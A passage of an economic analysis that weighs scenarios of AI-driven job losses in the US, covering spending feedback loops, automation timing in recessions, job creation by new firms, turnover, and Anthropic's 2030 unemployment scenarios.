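Citrini expects spending to fall a lot because the people losing their jobs are well paid. The top tenth of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending. In the scenario, a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts spending on non-essentials by 3–4%. Spending falls late because high earners can live on savings for two or three quarters. Loans to software companies then go bad, and house prices drop in cities with many technology workers.

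Lower spending alone would not keep the loop going, although Citrini says it has "no natural brake". Suppose that for every 100 jobs lost to AI, lower spending eliminates another 30, the next round eliminates nine more, and so on. The total is 100/(1 − 0.3), or about 143. If each round were 60% as large as the one before, the total would be 250. The total would grow without limit only if each lost job led to the loss of at least one more. Shareholders and customers also spend some of the money that firms save, and AI budgets pay people who build data centres. Lower spending could therefore make a wave of AI layoffs considerably worse, but the wave would continue only if AI kept replacing more people.

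Unemployment has not risen as fast as in Citrini's scenario. For October 2026, Citrini imagined fewer than 5.5 million job openings and about 1.7 unemployed people per opening, which implies roughly 9.4 million unemployed people. The actual number in November was 6.9 million. According to Fortune (2026), Citadel Securities used current economic data to argue against the scenario. Citadel also argued that computing would become too expensive, but that limit lasts only while computing is scarce.

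### How the cost barriers could fail

If AI could install itself and check its own work, it would remove the two largest costs. In the example from the first section, an AI system costs $200,000 to install and saves $84 on each $120 task, after paying for half an hour of human review. Suppose better AI cuts the installation cost to $40,000 and the review to six minutes. The saving rises to $108 per task, and the firm recovers the installation cost after about 370 tasks instead of 2,400. A firm with 200 tasks a year would need just under two years instead of twelve. Because a new model reaches every customer on the same day, thousands of small firms could pass the break-even point together.

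The main obstacle is still judging whether work is acceptable. Human evaluators rejected at least half of the freelance work that the Center for AI Safety's automated judge approved. A firm that relied on such a judge would spend less on review but later bear the cost of the mistakes it missed.

A general improvement in AI could also close off the jobs that displaced workers would normally move to. When telephone exchanges became automatic, young women who would have been operators became typists or waitresses. A customer service agent replaced by AI today might look for work as a bookkeeper or office administrator, but the same model may be reducing demand for those jobs too. Lichtenberg reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, doubts that AI is general enough for this yet. McCrory describes its abilities as "stubbornly jagged" and points out that there is no O\*NET occupation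 in which Claude handles every task.

New firms can eliminate jobs at companies that never adopt AI by taking their customers. Suppose AI-based start-ups need a fifth as many people for the same sales and take 5% of a market each year. Employment in the industry then falls by 4% a year, even if integration costs keep established firms from automating. But start-ups rarely grow that fast across a whole economy. US firms founded from 1978 onwards took 20 years to reach 42% of payroll employment, or about two percentage points a year.

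Employers can also cut staff because they wrongly expect AI to save them money. Commonwealth Bank did this on a small scale in 2025, and reversed the decision within weeks. About 56% of US employees work at firms with at least 250 employees. If all of these firms cut 5% of their staff in the same year, 2.8% of US employees would lose their jobs, even if the AI turned out to be useless. The firms would have to rehire, but that could be slow, as Klarna took more than a year to start. Nothing on this scale has happened so far. The cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2026 affect only about 0.1% of US workers.

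### Automation in recessions

A recession could lead many employers to make such cuts at the same time. In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu studied routine occupations, such as clerical and factory work, which computers and machines were gradually taking over. Roughly nine tenths of the jobs lost in these occupations from the mid-1980s onwards disappeared within a year of a recession. Most didn't come back when the economy recovered.

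This timing has plausible explanations. When sales are good, a firm may keep workers it could do without, because layoffs are expensive and managers are busy filling orders. When sales fall, it has to cut staff anyway, and the remaining workers have time to install new systems. Once sales recover, the firm uses those systems instead of rehiring.

Suppose AI makes 1% of US jobs unnecessary each year, but employers put off the cuts for five years and then make them all in a one-year recession. Statistics from the first five years would show nothing unusual. During the recession, about 8.3 million people would lose their jobs because of AI, on top of those who would have lost their jobs anyway. If none of the 8.3 million found work that year, the unemployment rate would be almost five percentage points higher.

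The historical evidence is weaker outside the United States. The economists Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels examined 71 recessions in 17 developed countries and found that employment did not recover more slowly after recent recessions than after earlier ones, even in industries with a lot of routine work. If technology alone caused jobless recoveries, other rich countries should have had them too. Jaimovich and Siu's result also rests on only three recessions.

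Anthropic's researchers say they could easily detect a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the most exposed quarter of occupations would double from 3% to 6%. This doubling had not happened when they published in March, according to Fortune (2026). If those occupations employ a quarter of the labour force, it would add only about 0.75 percentage points to the national rate.

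### Would new firms create enough jobs?

Esposito and Zhang argue in a November 2026 paper that job losses from a new technology appear before the jobs it creates. In existing work, a firm with customers and procedures can use AI to save labour fairly soon. New activity takes longer to create jobs. A founder may write software faster with AI, but still has to find customers before hiring anyone, and often works unpaid in the meantime. Payroll statistics therefore show the losses sooner than the gains.

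Their main historical evidence comes from the computing era. Between 1982 and 1998, new US firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms had a net loss of nearly a million. Each year's new firms still had about 80% of their original jobs five years later. This shows that new firms matter for job growth, but not that computers created the jobs. New firms have no earlier jobs to lose, so they count as adding jobs in any period, whatever the technology.

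To better isolate the effect of technology, Esposito and Zhang compared 84 industries by how exposed their occupations were to automation patents. By 1982, an industry with exposure one standard deviation above average had lost about 5% more of its 1978 employment at older firms than an average industry, and had gained less than 1% more at newer firms. By 1998, the estimated differences were a 9% loss at older firms and a 6% gain at newer ones, but both margins of error were larger than the estimates. The evidence supports the early losses well, but not the later recovery.

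For AI, they used records of jobs gained and lost at US workplaces in 72 industries from late 2022 to early 2026. In industries one standard deviation more exposed to language models, job gains at new workplaces were higher by 0.2% of 2019 employment, but net losses at continuing workplaces were higher by 1.1%, which left overall employment 0.9% lower. The 95% range for the overall effect runs from a loss of 2.8% to a gain of 1.1%, so the records are compatible with no effect or a moderate loss. Other researchers have found 10–20% more start-ups in industries where AI helps with founding a firm, but these start-ups tend to be small.

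### How much the speed of AI matters

Esposito and Zhang then simulate an AI improvement that gets 50% more work out of the same computing and makes it 25% easier to begin developing a new product. In the simulation, firms use AI on a task whenever computing and review cost less than a person. After their costs fall, existing products gain customers gradually, closing half the gap to their eventual sales in about three and a half years. The second column below assumes this gradual growth, and the third assumes that existing products' sales never grow.

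| Time the efficiency gain takes to spread | Largest fall in paid hours | Largest fall if existing products never expand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| 2 years | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| 5 years | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 7 years | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 10 years | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Hours recover after about three years if the gain is sudden, and after about seven if it spreads over seven years. Hours fall because firms save labour faster than they can find new customers. If existing products could expand immediately, even the sudden gain would cut hours by less than 0.1%.

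Several assumptions make the simulation look reassuring:

- **The improvement is small.** Getting 50% more from the same computing cuts its cost per task by a third. Zhu's quality-adjusted price index, one of the slower estimates of AI progress, shows the price of a token halving in a single year. The seven-year case therefore spreads less than a year's progress over seven years.
- **Review never gets cheaper.** Each AI task always needs a fifth of the time a person would have taken to do it, which rules out AI that checks itself.
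- **Wages fall freely.** In the sudden case, real wages immediately drop by 9%, and everybody who wants to work at the new wage can. If employers couldn't cut pay, hours would probably fall further.
- **Richer people choose to work a little less.** If they don't, hours are 2.4% higher after 15 years in the sudden case. If they cut back more than Esposito and Zhang assume, hours are still 0.5% lower.

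Everyone in the model who looks for work finds it, so the fall in hours is also not a forecast of unemployment. If the whole 4.6% fall came from lost jobs and everyone who lost one kept looking for work, US unemployment would rise from 4.0% to about 8.4%.

Both authors work at micro1, a company that recruits people to train and evaluate AI models, and Esposito is also at Northeastern University. Their employer benefits if people believe that AI creates new kinds of work, but they report the results that weaken their case, including the imprecise estimates for 1998.

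### When ordinary turnover can absorb the losses

US employers hire roughly 5 million people in an ordinary month, and almost as many leave or lose their jobs. If the 10.3 million entry-level jobs in the earlier example disappeared evenly over five years, about 170,000 would be lost each month, or one for every 30 people hired. If they disappeared in one year, about 860,000 would be lost each month, or one for every six people hired.

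This comparison makes the losses look easier to absorb than they are, because most new hires replace somebody who has just left. If the employer gives the work to AI instead, that opening disappears. Turnover doesn't create jobs, although it lets employers reduce their workforce without dismissing people.

Suppose an occupation employs a million people and 10% of them leave each year. Without AI, employers would hire 100,000 replacements.

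| Fall in the number of workers needed in a year | New people hired | People dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100,000 | 0 |
| 4% | 60,000 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | 0 | 50,000 |

Employers can cut up to 10% of jobs by not replacing people who leave, so everyone who wants to stay keeps their job but people looking for work find fewer openings. The weak employment of young Americans in jobs exposed to AI fits this pattern. To cut more than 10%, employers have to dismiss people as well.

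Whether unemployment rises depends on how long the people affected take to find other work. If the pace of displacement is steady,

extra unemployment = share of the workforce displaced each year × average years of searching

where "displaced" includes people whom an employer would otherwise have hired. The table gives the result in percentage points.

| Share displaced each year | 3 months of searching | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
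|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 2% | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 5% | 1.25 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |

The first row is close to the average pace in Anthropic's middle scenario for 2030. In that scenario, Anthropic estimates that 2.5% of workers leave knowledge work over four years because of AI. That 2.5% is made up of 1.8% who have moved to other occupations by 2030 and 0.7% who still need to.

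Faster displacement is also likely to make job searches longer, because more people would be competing for the same openings and more would have to retrain. If displacement rose from 2% to 5% a year and the average search from six months to two years, extra unemployment would rise from one percentage point to ten, even though displacement had grown only two and a half times. This is the strongest reason to think that unemployment could rise fairly abruptly, even in a labour market that has adjusted well to AI so far.

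### What forecasters expect

Amodei's own head of economics, McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year, according to Lichtenberg. He also said that standard economic models allow for a much more extreme outcome if AI begins to automate innovation.

Some sceptics rely on the record of earlier predictions. *Will AI Really Eliminate Entry-Level Jobs?* (2026), published by ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours new technology, reports that its writer won a ten-year bet that unemployment would be below 7.5%. Most of those ten years passed before AI agents could do much office work, so the bet is weak evidence about the next ten.

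Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030 imply very different unemployment rates. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives the results for the whole economy:

| Scenario | Share of tasks for which people use AI | Effect on GDP | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | +1.6% | Little change |
| Substantial | 12% | +8.3% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | +32% | Nearly 12% |

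Only the extreme scenario reaches Amodei's range. It requires AI to do, unsupervised, nearly all the knowledge work it is capable of, and probably to help build its own successors. Knowledge workers end up earning 11.5% less than they would have without AI, and other workers 34% more. The model leaves out recessions and the effect of job losses on spending, so a loop like Citrini's would add to the 12%.

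Economists who read a draft disagreed about which scenarios to take seriously. According to Anthropic, some considered the extreme one a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. Some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. More than one thought the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress.

The public's expectations are close to the middle scenario. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults what AI would be able to do, how widely people would use it and how long displaced workers would take to find a job. With the typical answers as inputs, the model projects unemployment of around 5% in 2030. About one respondent in ten gave answers in line with the extreme scenario. However, the public has no record of forecasting unemployment well.

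In the model, almost all of the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027, so an unemployment rate of 4.0% in late 2026 is compatible with any of them.
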